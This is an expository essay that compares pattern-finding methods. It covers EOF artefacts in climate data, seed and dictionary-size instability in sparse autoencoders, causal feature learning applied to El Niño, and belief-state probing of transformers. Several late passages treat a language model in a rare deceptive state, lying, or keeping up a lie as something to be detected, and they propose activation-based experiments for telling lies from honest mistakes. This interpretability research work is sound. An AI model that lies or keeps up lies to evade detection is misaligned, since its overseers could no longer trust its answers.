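Dommenget and Latif (2002), in *A Cautionary Note on the Interpretation of EOFs*, warned that climate scientists were mistaking such patterns for physical modes. They built artificial data from known processes and showed that neither EOFs nor varimax reliably recovered those processes. They then questioned the usual reading of patterns in the tropical Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Northern Hemisphere pressure. In the Indian Ocean, the first pattern of surface temperature has one sign across the basin and the next is a see-saw between west and east, just as with the three stations. The see-saw may still be a physical mode, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the order in which PCA produces its patterns. Forecasters still use an Indian Ocean dipole index, and some of the models that Panahi and Bracco test use it as an input.

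The dispute over the Northern Hemisphere began with Thompson and Wallace's *The Arctic oscillation signature in the wintertime geopotential height and temperature fields* (1998). They studied the first EOF of winter sea-level pressure, the Arctic Oscillation, in which pressure over the Arctic varies against pressure over both the Atlantic and the Pacific. It was more strongly linked to temperatures across Eurasia than the older North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure see-saw between Iceland and the Azores. The two indices correlate at 0.92, so they are nearly interchangeable as summaries, but the Arctic Oscillation suggests a mechanism that circles the pole, while the North Atlantic Oscillation suggests one confined to the Atlantic.

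Ambaum, Hoskins and Stephenson (2001), in *Arctic Oscillation or North Atlantic Oscillation?*, used three variables to show how the Pacific could enter the pattern without a link to the Azores. In their example, the Azores (A) and the Pacific (P) are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and Iceland (I) equals −A − P. The first component then has weights of 1 for A, −2 for I and 1 for P, and accounts for 75% of the variance. The weights for A and P have the same sign only because both variables are negatively correlated with I.

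The real data, 76 winter months from 1979 to 1997, look similar. In a later correction, Ambaum, Hoskins and Stephenson reported a correlation of −0.58 between the Azores and Iceland and one of −0.11 between the Azores and the Pacific, which could easily be chance. They also revised the correlation between Iceland and the Pacific from −0.22, which they had called insignificant, to −0.29, which is significant (p = 0.012). They maintained that their conclusions stood, but this change weakens the claim that the Pacific varies separately.

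Ambaum and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. A physical mode should appear in every quantity it affects. Over the whole hemisphere, the first component of pressure was the Arctic Oscillation, but the first component of a measure of air flow about 1.5 km up was a Pacific pattern, and the second was the North Atlantic Oscillation. When they analysed only Europe and the Atlantic, the first components of pressure, flow, wind and temperature all showed the North Atlantic Oscillation, and their indices correlated at 0.86 to 0.98.

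Even a correlation of zero between A and P would not show that the two oceans are unconnected. In the three-variable example, the first component adds 0.5 to the covariance of A and P, and the second, in which they vary in opposite directions, subtracts 0.5. Two real processes of these strengths would therefore produce the same covariance matrix as two unconnected oceans. Defenders of the Arctic Oscillation argued that a Pacific mode hides the link between the oceans in roughly this way. Ambaum and colleagues also accepted that a mechanism acting around the whole pole could disturb the flow at random longitudes and leave distant places uncorrelated. They favoured the North Atlantic Oscillation but did not think that such statistics could decide between physical explanations.

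### Checks on climate modes

Much of the routine checking concerns sampling error. A rule of thumb from Gerald North and colleagues (1982) puts the error of an eigenvalue λ at about λ√(2/n) for n independent samples. If two eigenvalues differ by less than this, the data can't separate their patterns, and another sample may give a different mixture of them. The Arctic Oscillation, with 25% of the variance, has an error of about 4 percentage points and lies 11 points above the next pattern, so it passes easily. *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions* (2005) extends the check from the eigenvalues to the patterns.

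A pattern that passes this test would reappear in another sample, but it could still be an artefact. The see-saw between the weather stations, for example, would still account for 25% of the variance in an infinite sample. To detect such artefacts, climate scientists map how strongly every place correlates with one chosen place, analyse regions separately, or compare several physical quantities, as Ambaum and colleagues did. Analysing regions separately again requires choosing boundaries, and that choice is only as good as the knowledge of the atmosphere behind it.

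### Phantom oscillations

The same artefact appears in neuroscience data recorded over time. If the three stations are replaced by three moments in a trial, the see-saw becomes a signal that starts high and ends low. With many moments, the components become waves, and plotting one against another gives smooth arcs and loops. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) proved that data without oscillations can have oscillating components. Smoothness is enough to cause this, and so are shifts in time or space. Almost all neuroscience data have at least one of these properties.

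The effect of shifts is easy to derive. Suppose a group of neurons fires in one burst per trial, with the shape f(t), but the burst comes slightly earlier or later each time. For a small shift s,

f(t + s) ≈ f(t) + s f′(t)

The trials differ mainly by multiples of f′(t), the slope of the burst. The slope is positive while activity rises and negative while it falls, so the first component looks like one cycle of an oscillation even though the neurons fired only once.

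Cross-validation, the usual safeguard, repeats the analysis on held-out trials. Shinn found that it doesn't expose phantom oscillations, because the held-out trials are just as smooth or just as variable in timing. He proposed specific checks for phantom oscillations, and looking at single trials also helps. Neurons that really do oscillate can produce the same components, so a suspicious shape doesn't prove there is an artefact. Dyer and Kording make the more general point that the method optimizes a statistical property of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation of the plot.

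### How sparse autoencoders work

Panahi and Bracco compress the tropical Pacific with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns thirteen monthly fields into 32 numbers and whose decoder approximately rebuilds the fields from them. Because the network is non-linear, its 32 numbers do as well as 89 to 172 EOFs. A sparse autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder usually produces many more numbers than it receives, and only a few of them can be nonzero at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this idea to early neuroscientists, who proposed that the brain represents what it perceives by activating a few elements from a large stock.

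For a layer's activations h, the computation is:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder multiplies the activations by the matrix W₁ and adds the constants b₁. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the popular TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. The nonzero numbers in z are the strengths of the active features. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers call the full set of directions the dictionary.

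Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Versions without a fixed k add a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so a feature becomes active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh its penalty. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the network could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making fewer features active.

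If the activations really are sums of a few underlying features, we might hope that training identifies those features, except for their order and scale. Barez and colleagues note that theory supports this when the true directions are nearly at right angles to one another, but that language models probably violate this condition.

### Dependence on the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights a training run starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder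 direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's (1 means identical directions, 0 means a right angle). Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given one still had no counterpart in any other. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that a researcher would have found interesting. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective's many local minima, since a run's starting point can affect which one it settles in. PCA avoids this problem when no two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal, because the matrix then determines the patterns.

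Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. In autoencoders with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, about 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Paulo and Belrose because they are based only on decoder directions. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

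The unstable features may still reflect something real. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can serve as its axes, so two runs could find the same plane and divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also approximated those of other runs well. The same problem arises with two EOFs whose eigenvalues are nearly equal, because the data determine the plane they span but not their directions within it.

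However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the whole activation space's, so two runs would overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Longer training doesn't remove the instability, because the share of unstable features levelled off near 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments. An older design with a penalty instead of a fixed k had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83% of the variance with about 62 features active, compared with 89% for TopK with 64. It may be better to pool the features of several runs, keep those that reappear most often, and train briefly from there. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained more stable dictionaries this way with nearly the same reconstruction quality, though the method requires training several autoencoders.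 Researchers can also make claims about groups of features instead of single ones, as *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for a weather model.

### Dependence on dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Adding features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

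A larger dictionary also combines features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a layer with two units outputs (3, 4) for a blue square, and the dictionary contains "blue" with direction (1, 0) and "square" with direction (0, 1). The decoder can rebuild the activations as 3 × blue + 4 × square. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, "blue square", with direction (0.6, 0.8), the decoder can rebuild them as 5 × blue square. This uses one active feature instead of two and lowers the sum of strengths from 7 to 5. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

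To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is incomplete, but it shows that features in a large dictionary are often not elementary. They found no dictionary size that gives a complete list of elementary features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task.

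Specific features can also leave gaps in general ones, which is known as absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a feature for that word is active and already includes part of the general direction. A feature for deception could similarly activate on most lies but not on a familiar type that has its own feature, and someone who tested it on a mixed set of examples might not notice the gap.

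### Lessons from component analysis

The artefacts of the three weather stations don't carry over directly. Sparse autoencoder features can lie at any angle to one another, so a see-saw doesn't have to follow a one-signed pattern. The units of a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect waves across them. Waves can appear when researchers apply PCA to ordered data from a network, such as its weights over the course of training. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018 that even a high-dimensional random walk traces smooth, regular curves when plotted by its principal components.

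In AI, as in climate science, the method's built-in biases shape the result. Varimax favors compact patterns and finds regions even where there are none, while a sparse autoencoder favors few active features and finds "blue square". Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out such a bias, because all the runs share it. PCA gives the same answer every time and still produces the spurious see-saw. A feature that appears in all 96 runs is therefore not an accident of the starting weights, but it could still be a product of the sparsity limit. Varying the autoencoder's design and size as well as the seed would be the counterpart of Ambaum and colleagues' comparison of pressure, wind and temperature. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing several designs and treating the features as one workable approximation among several.

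A more basic limitation of both methods is that they favor patterns that account for a lot of variation, whatever their effects. In the simulated neurons of the previous section, PCA would give a prominent place to the shared rhythm, although the image has no influence on it. Missing a rare pattern with large effects is more worrying for safety. If a model is in a deceptive state in one text out of 100,000, that state contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error. Learning a feature for it would therefore barely improve the training objective, even if the state completely determines the model's output in that text.

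## Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning avoids the bias towards large patterns by grouping states according to what follows them. A rare state can get its own group if its effects are distinctive, while states that differ only in a prominent pattern stay together if that pattern makes no difference to the outcome. The method estimates these groups, called the observational partition, from recordings, and experiments then show which of them to merge.

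### The algorithm

Comparing the effects of states directly would require estimating the probability of every outcome for every state of the cause, and no realistic data set is large enough to do that for a pair of maps with 990 numbers. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) therefore presents a method that doesn't estimate these probabilities. It needs only pairs of a cause x and an effect y, such as a week's wind map and the same week's temperature map.

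1. Train a neural network f to predict y from x by minimizing the squared error Σ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖². The best prediction by this standard is the average outcome, so f(x) approximates E[Y | x].
2. Cluster the predictions. Causes with similar predictions form a group, however different the causes themselves look.
3. For each effect y and each cause group w, collect the effects that occurred with w and measure the distance from y to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. A short distance means that effects like y are common in that group. This gives each effect a list with one distance per cause group.
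4. Cluster the lists. Effects with similar lists form a group.

Suppose the effect is a single temperature and there are two wind groups, A and B. The thermometer reads 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 29.9, 30.0 and 30.1 °C with winds from A, and 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 °C with winds from B. With k = 2, we find the distance from each reading to the second-nearest other reading in each group. For 20.0, this is 0.1 degrees in A and 5.0 degrees in B, so its list is (0.1, 5.0). The reading of 30.0 has the same list, and the reading of 25.0 has (4.9, 0.1). Step 4 therefore puts 20 and 30 degrees in one group and 25 in another. Clustering the temperatures themselves would produce three groups, separating 20 from 30 degrees even though they are equally good evidence about the wind.

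### When equal means are misleading

The second step compares averages, although the definition requires the whole distributions to be equal. Equal means are necessary for equal distributions, but not sufficient. In the thermometer example, the average is 25 °C in both wind groups, so the network would predict 25 °C for every wind and the second step would merge A and B. A real run would therefore never reach the third step with two groups.

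Chalupka and colleagues judged this risk smaller than the risk of estimating high-dimensional probabilities badly. That seems reasonable for temperature maps, since two wind patterns with different effects would be grouped together only if their average effects matched in all 495 cells. It is less reasonable for an effect with one or two dimensions. For example, if researchers score a language model's answers from 0 (a lie) to 1 (the full truth), an internal state that leads to a lie half the time and to the full truth otherwise has the same average score as one that always leads to a half-truth scored 0.5.

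Predicting a distribution instead of an average fixes this. Chalupka's doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), used a network that outputs a weighted sum of four bell curves, which can represent the two peaks at 20 and 30 degrees. Training this network takes more data than training one that predicts averages, but its predictions don't have to be very accurate, because the next step only uses them to decide which causes have similar effects.

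### Merging groups that behave alike

Clustering methods usually require the user to choose the number of groups in advance. Chalupka recommends choosing slightly more groups than expected and then merging those that behave alike. He illustrates this with simulated data on the colour of a room's walls and the skin conductance of the person inside. The data contain four true groups of colours and two of skin responses, but he set the number of groups to six for each.

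He decided which colour groups to merge by comparing the distributions of responses that followed them. His measure, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. Merging the groups with small distances between them recovered the four colour groups, but with slightly wrong boundaries because one of the original six had straddled a true boundary. On the response side, merging left the two true groups and a small spurious one between them.

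Effect groups differ in size, so their probabilities need an extra rescaling step before the groups are compared. Suppose one group has probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.08 after three causes, and another has 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The second group is a quarter as common after each cause, but the ratios between its probabilities are the same. Dividing each list by its sum gives (0.59, 0.29, 0.12) for both, so the groups should be merged.

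The four colour groups are still only observational, because a hidden variable in the simulation affects both the colour and the skin response. Chalupka therefore picked one colour from each group and simulated an experiment with 25 trials per colour. The four colours produced strong responses in 22, 1, 6 and 23 trials. He merged the two groups with high rates and the two with low rates, leaving only the distinction between reddish and other colours. The gap between 1 and 6 is due to chance, since the true probability is 10% for both. With so few trials, a stricter threshold for merging would have kept these two groups apart, so the number of macro-states depends partly on the number of trials.

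### El Niño in wind and temperature maps

The 13,140 pairs of maps in the Pacific study are running weekly averages, one for each day, so neighbouring maps share six of their seven days. Chalupka and colleagues paired the wind and temperature maps without a time delay and asked for four groups of each. They named each group after how its average map differed from the overall average. In the table, "cold" and "warm" refer to the water off the American coast, and each row gives the probabilities of the temperature groups for one wind group.

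| Winds, compared with the average | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly on the western equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

El Niño maps occurred only when winds were unusually westerly, as the physics of weakened trade winds would suggest, and then only a quarter of the time. The algorithm in this study had no merging step. Merging would probably have made no difference with four groups, because no two rows of the table are alike and no column is close to a multiple of another.

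To check the group names, Chalupka and colleagues computed each map's Niño 3.4 anomaly relative to the normal temperature for the same week of the year. They defined a group's precision as the share of its maps beyond a given threshold. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño group were more than 0.5 °C above normal, and about 85% of those in the La Niña group were more than 0.5 °C below. For strong events, beyond 1.5 °C, the precision was about 25% for El Niño and 50% for La Niña. In the paper's prose, more than half of the maps in both groups are beyond the strong threshold, which contradicts its formal figure for El Niño. Precision also doesn't measure what share of all El Niño weeks ended up in the El Niño group, and some could be among the "warm" maps.

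As another check, Chalupka and colleagues examined where the groups differ by matching each La Niña map with the most similar El Niño map and averaging the differences. The main change was in the Niño 3.4 region, although the algorithm had no information about that region. Turning a "warm" map into an El Niño map likewise required a tongue of warm water reaching westward into the region, not just warm water near the coast.

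### Comparison with plain clustering and shuffled data

Chalupka and colleagues compared causal feature learning with k-means, a simpler, standard clustering method. K-means places k centres among the data, assigns each map to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its maps, and repeats the last two steps. With 4 to 16 clusters, its precision never exceeded that of causal feature learning, and with four it was much lower. K-means groups maps that resemble one another, and the strongest resemblances in the Pacific apparently have little to do with El Niño.

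They also varied the number of groups in their method from 2 to 16. With two or three groups, the method could not isolate El Niño or La Niña. Above four, the precision was high and rose slowly, because the most precise El Niño group at each step was a subset of the one before. Some of this rise is automatic, since smaller groups tend to be purer and the measure uses the best group. K-means also benefits from this effect, so comparing the two methods at the same number of groups is fair.

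As a control, they shuffled the maps in time so that each wind map was paired with a random temperature map. All four wind groups then had nearly the same effects, with probabilities of about 8%, 40%, 25% and 27% for the four temperature groups. The algorithm had been told to return four wind groups, but they count as one under the definition because their effects were nearly the same. None of the temperature groups contained a large share of El Niño or La Niña maps. The algorithm had therefore not singled out El Niño in the original data just because such maps are uncommon, since they are equally uncommon in the shuffled data.

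### What the Pacific study left open

The study shows that El Niño is a natural unit in the relation between winds and temperatures, and that a method can find it without the official index. It doesn't show that the winds cause El Niño, because the data are observational and the feedback between wind and sea violates a condition of the coarsening theorem. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still write that two wind maps in the same group are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature groups. That guarantee depends on the theorem, the equal-means shortcut and having enough data, so it is better to treat the groups as hypotheses.

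The seasons may also be a confounder. The winds and the coastal water temperatures both change over the year, and the maps were only interpolated and averaged by week, which leaves the annual cycle in place. Some of the pattern in the table could therefore be seasonal. Shuffling individual days can't detect this, because it breaks the seasonal link along with every other link. Shuffling whole years would be a stricter test, because January winds would still be paired with January temperatures.

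Chalupka and colleagues also chose the number of groups. They call their choice of four "rather arbitrary", and their results with more groups suggest that El Niño has finer structure. The data support a distinct El Niño group over a wide range of settings, but they don't show that the Pacific has four states.

### A simulated recording of 100 neurons

The true groups are known exactly for the simulated neurons described earlier, unlike for the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy images, 2,500 for each combination of bars (horizontal, vertical, both or neither), and one recording per image. They shuffled the order of the neurons so that the algorithm could not use their positions.

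This was an older version of the algorithm, which does estimate probabilities. It compressed the data with autoencoders, then estimated the probability density of each recording given each image. It put these estimates in a table with one row per image and one column per recording. It then clustered the rows and the columns, counted how often each cluster of recordings followed each cluster of images, and merged clusters with similar counts. The initial clusters were imperfect, and one mixed recordings that contained only the 30 Hz rhythm with some that also contained the pulse. After merging, the algorithm had the correct four groups of images and four groups of recordings, with probabilities close to the true ones. For an image with both bars, for example, the true probabilities are 0.64 for both responses, 0.16 for each response alone and 0.04 for neither.

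The algorithm passed the test by ignoring the shared rhythm of the neurons that the image doesn't affect. Chalupka and colleagues expect that clustering the recordings directly would split each true group in two, one half with the irrelevant rhythm and one without, but they don't report trying this. The conditions were favourable because the data came from a simulated experiment without confounding, and the images contained every relevant combination of features in equal numbers, which an experimenter could arrange only by already knowing which features matter.

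Chalupka and colleagues then looked for simpler causes within these groups. One algorithm tries every way of merging the effect groups and works out which cause groups must stay separate in each case. To predict only whether a pulse occurs, the four groups of images can be reduced to two, those with a horizontal bar and those without. The rhythm depends only on the vertical bar. The probabilities for the two responses multiply, which also suggests that two independent mechanisms produce them. This description is more informative than a list of four states, but finding it takes a lot of computation. Four effect groups can be merged in 15 ways (including not merging any), and 16 groups in more than ten billion.

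### Later versions

Grouping forces a continuous quantity into categories, and El Niño events differ in strength. Höltgen (2021), in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, replaced the categories with continuous variables. One network predicts the temperature map from the wind map through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and a second network predicts the wind from the temperature in the same way. Each also has to predict the other's bottleneck. For each network, training minimizes

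prediction error + β × information kept in the bottleneck + γ × error in predicting the other bottleneck

Only information that the two maps share is useful enough to offset the penalty for keeping it, so the bottlenecks should contain the macro-variables and little else. Unlike with the autoencoders in the previous section, training does not favor keeping a pattern just because it varies a lot.

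On simulated data with two true pairs of variables, the method found two pairs at all nine settings of β and γ. On the Pacific maps, the number of temperature variables ranged from 2 to 16 depending on the settings the researcher chose, but two variables appeared every time. One followed warm water in the east and the other followed warm water further west. These match the eastern and central types of El Niño, which climate scientists already distinguish with rotated components.

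Höltgen also tried to infer the direction of causation without an experiment. If x causes y and independent noise is added to the result, the errors in predicting y from x are independent of x, but the errors in predicting x from y usually depend on y. Using this test, Höltgen identified the correct direction for the simulated variables but found no difference between the directions in the Pacific data. Höltgen had expected this because El Niño develops over months, so weekly maps are unlikely to show its causes.

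*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) applied the method to two randomized trials and extended the coarsening theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals. In a trial of job training, the algorithm grouped combinations of age, education and training status that had similar changes in income. Many young people were in the same group with or without training, which suggests that training did little for them. In a conventional regression, too, people above the average age gained more. However, only the training was randomized, so a difference between groups that comes from age is observational, even though the data come from an experiment.

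The second trial, of 3,347 people, gave some of them a free subscription to either a liberal or a conservative newspaper. The original analysis estimated that both papers made readers slightly more liberal, but neither effect was statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' characteristics with their group labels, the estimates showed each paper moving readers towards its own side. The new result is more intuitive, but the effects are so uncertain that a change of sign is weak evidence that the groups are better variables.

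Huang and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, as in the Pacific study. They also present a theorem that some grouping always approximately satisfies the definition, meaning that any sufficiently large part of a group has nearly the same average effect as the whole group. Finding such a grouping is therefore not, by itself, evidence of real macro-variables. Under the theorem, a small part of a group can still have completely different effects, and that part could include a rare deceptive state.

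### Uses on real brains

Neuroscience inspired the method, but results on real brain data are limited, and the clearest demonstration on neural data is still the simulation. Caltech SASE's *Causal Feature Learning* describes a project, led by Eberhardt and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, to work out whether behaviour should be related to single neurons, total activity or some other summary of brain activity. The project's two software engineers later designed the public CFL package.

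Brain injuries would be a natural application, with a map of the damaged tissue as the cause and a set of test scores as the effect. The groups would show which differences in damage matter for behaviour. But stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so certain regions tend to be damaged together. The algorithm could not separate their effects without patients with damage to only one of them.

The method has come closest to living brains in an experiment on perception. Chalupka trained ten networks, one per digit, to predict whether people would see that digit in an image. He then used each network to alter 1,000 images just enough to flip its prediction, and 200 online workers labelled the results. Where people disagreed with the network, it had relied on something that predicts the label but doesn't affect human perception. After Chalupka added the new labels to the training data and repeated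 the process, the networks learned to make small changes that altered what people saw. The experiment needed no brain recordings because the effect was people's responses.

### Grouping pasts by the futures they predict

Causal feature learning grew out of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others developed. It applies the same kind of grouping to sequences. Two pasts belong to the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

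P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

The theory calls these groups causal states, but they correspond to the observational partition, because the definition involves only observed sequences.

For example, suppose a source of 0s and 1s has two hidden states. In state A, it either produces a 0 and stays in A or produces a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A. After a 0, the 1s come in pairs. The pasts 011 and 01111 belong to the same group because the source is in A after both. The past 01 belongs to a different group because the next symbol must be a 1.

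Someone who starts watching in the middle and has seen only 1s can't tell which state the source is in, but can assign probabilities. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so the belief starts at 2/3 for A. Suppose that a 1 appears. Either the source was in A and moved to B, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or it was in B and moved to A, which also has probability 1/3. The belief in A is now 1/2. A second 1 returns it to 2/3, and the first 0 raises it to 1. In general, after a symbol x, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

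Σₛ belief(s) × P(x, s′ | s)

A good predictor has to keep track of these beliefs in some form. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, do this. They trained small transformers on sequences from known sources, calculated the ideal belief after each context, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. For a source with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the mapped activations.

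Another of their sources repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second and third bits match if the first is 0 and differ if it is 1, but the second bit is equally random either way. The transformer still represented the difference, spread over several layers. Researchers who grouped its states by their effect on the next symbol would have merged two states with different consequences one step later. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers calculate the beliefs with a modified form of the updating rule, since attention processes the earlier symbols in parallel rather than one by one.

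These experiments are encouraging because the theory specified the macro-variable, including its geometry, before anyone looked for it. But a linear map from activations to beliefs is a probe, so the usual objection to probes applies. The sources also had only a handful of hidden states, whereas nobody can list the hidden states behind human language. Finally, a belief state in this sense is about the process that produces the text. A model may represent that the speaker in a story is lying, which is different from the model itself stating something it represents as false.

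### A proposal for language models

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is a proposal, not an established method.

Researchers would begin by choosing a layer and a position in the text, such as the last word of the prompt, and recording the activations there for many prompts, including some that give the model a reason to lie. They would run each prompt many times and record the outcome each time, such as a refusal, a known falsehood or a correct answer. They would then train a second network to predict the probability of each outcome from the activations, and cluster the predictions. Predicting a separate probability for each outcome avoids the problem with averages, because it distinguishes a state that leads to lies half the time from one that leads to half-truths.

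The resulting groups are observational. To find the causal ones, researchers would take several activation states from each group, insert them into other prompts and let the model continue. The rest of the prompt also affects the answer, so they would average over prompts c:

P(Y | man(a)) = Σ꜀ P(Y | man(a), c) P(c)

Here a is the inserted activation state and Y is the outcome. Researchers would merge groups that have the same effects and split any group whose members turn out to differ. An average can hide differences here too, so it would be worth checking whether the effects agree across types of prompt. Unlike the Pacific, a forward pass has no feedback, and each experiment takes so little compute that researchers can test hundreds of states per group.

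Rare states would still be a problem, as they are for sparse autoencoders. Under the definition, a rare deceptive state should have its own group, but the network that predicts the outcomes would learn little about it unless researchers deliberately collected prompts that produce it.

The choice of outcomes matters even more. If the answer is the only effect measured, a lie and an honest mistake with the same wording belong in the same group. As with the source of random bits, the difference may appear only later. Researchers could include the model's answers to follow-up questions, such as whether it is sure, or what it would tell someone with no stake in the matter. A model that was mistaken would probably repeat the error, while one that lied might give a different answer. But if a model keeps up the lie in response to every question, its state has the same measured effects as a mistaken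 model's, so grouping by those effects cannot separate the two.

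## Modelling how the macro-variables drive one another

Grouping states by their effects connects one cause with one effect. But El Niño affects the Indian Ocean, the Pacific and Indian Oceans both affect rainfall in East Africa, and the Pacific's winds and water affect each other. To describe such a system, researchers need a model in which the current values of several macro-variables determine their next values, or at least the probabilities of those values. If the model is good, they can run it forward from today's values, or set one variable and see how the others respond.

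### Components and lagged links

Climate scientists usually reduce the maps to a few rotated principal components, each with one value per week or month, and then work out which components affect which others later. A lagged correlation between two components doesn't show that one affects the other. Suppose a warm Pacific changes the weather in region A after one month and in region B after two. The weather in A then predicts the weather in B a month later, although A has no effect on B. But once the earlier Pacific temperature is known, the weather in A doesn't help to predict the weather in B. This conditional independence is a reason to leave out a link from A to B.

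PCMCI, an algorithm that Jakob Runge and colleagues published in 2019, applies this idea to many time series at once. For each variable, it collects the past values that help to predict it and drops those that add nothing once the stronger ones are known. The remaining values are the variable's provisional parents. To test a link from X at time t − τ to Y at time t, the algorithm then checks whether

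X(t−τ) ⫫ Y(t) | other parents of Y(t), parents of X(t−τ)

where ⫫ means "is independent of". It keeps the link only if the data contradict this statement. Including the parents of X matters because climate variables change slowly, and two slowly drifting series often look related by chance. Once the test accounts for their pasts, it compares only their new fluctuations.

PCMCI can infer causal links from observations only under strong assumptions. The data must include every common cause, causes must precede their effects by at least one time step, the mechanisms must stay the same throughout the record, and no two influences may cancel exactly. PCMCI also takes the components from the first stage as given, so a poor choice of components can produce wrong links even if all these assumptions hold for the original maps.

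### How averaging can create a link

An example from Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, shows how this happens. Let w and e be the sea temperatures in the western and eastern halves of a region. They vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Rainfall in two distant places depends on both halves, but more on the eastern one:

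R₁ = w + 2e + noise₁

R₂ = w + 2e + noise₂

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Neither rainfall affects the other, and the two rainfalls are independent given w and e.

Now suppose the researcher keeps only the regional sum S = w + e, which is equivalent to the average. S has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 3 with each rainfall, and the two rainfalls have a covariance of 5. Conditioning on S reduces this covariance by 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5, to 0.5. It also reduces the variance of each rainfall from 6 to 1.5, so a correlation of 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 remains. With 200 months of data, the standard error is about 0.07, so the test will show strong evidence of a link that doesn't exist. More data would only strengthen this false evidence. The link appears because S gives both halves equal weight although the eastern half matters twice as much, so S doesn't fully capture what drives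 the rain.

Averaging can also hide a real link. If rainfall depends on w − e, it is uncorrelated with w + e, so the region would appear not to affect rainfall.

Ninad and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true links. Researchers run the discovery algorithm on the aggregated variables and note which variables it finds to be independent or dependent, and under which conditions. They then test each finding on the data from all the grid cells. The independence score is the share of the independences that also hold in that data, and the dependence score is the corresponding share of the dependences. A hidden link lowers the independence score, while a false link, like the one between the two rainfalls, lowers the dependence score. If the chosen score is too low, a procedure called Adag adds another principal component for each region and repeats the analysis.

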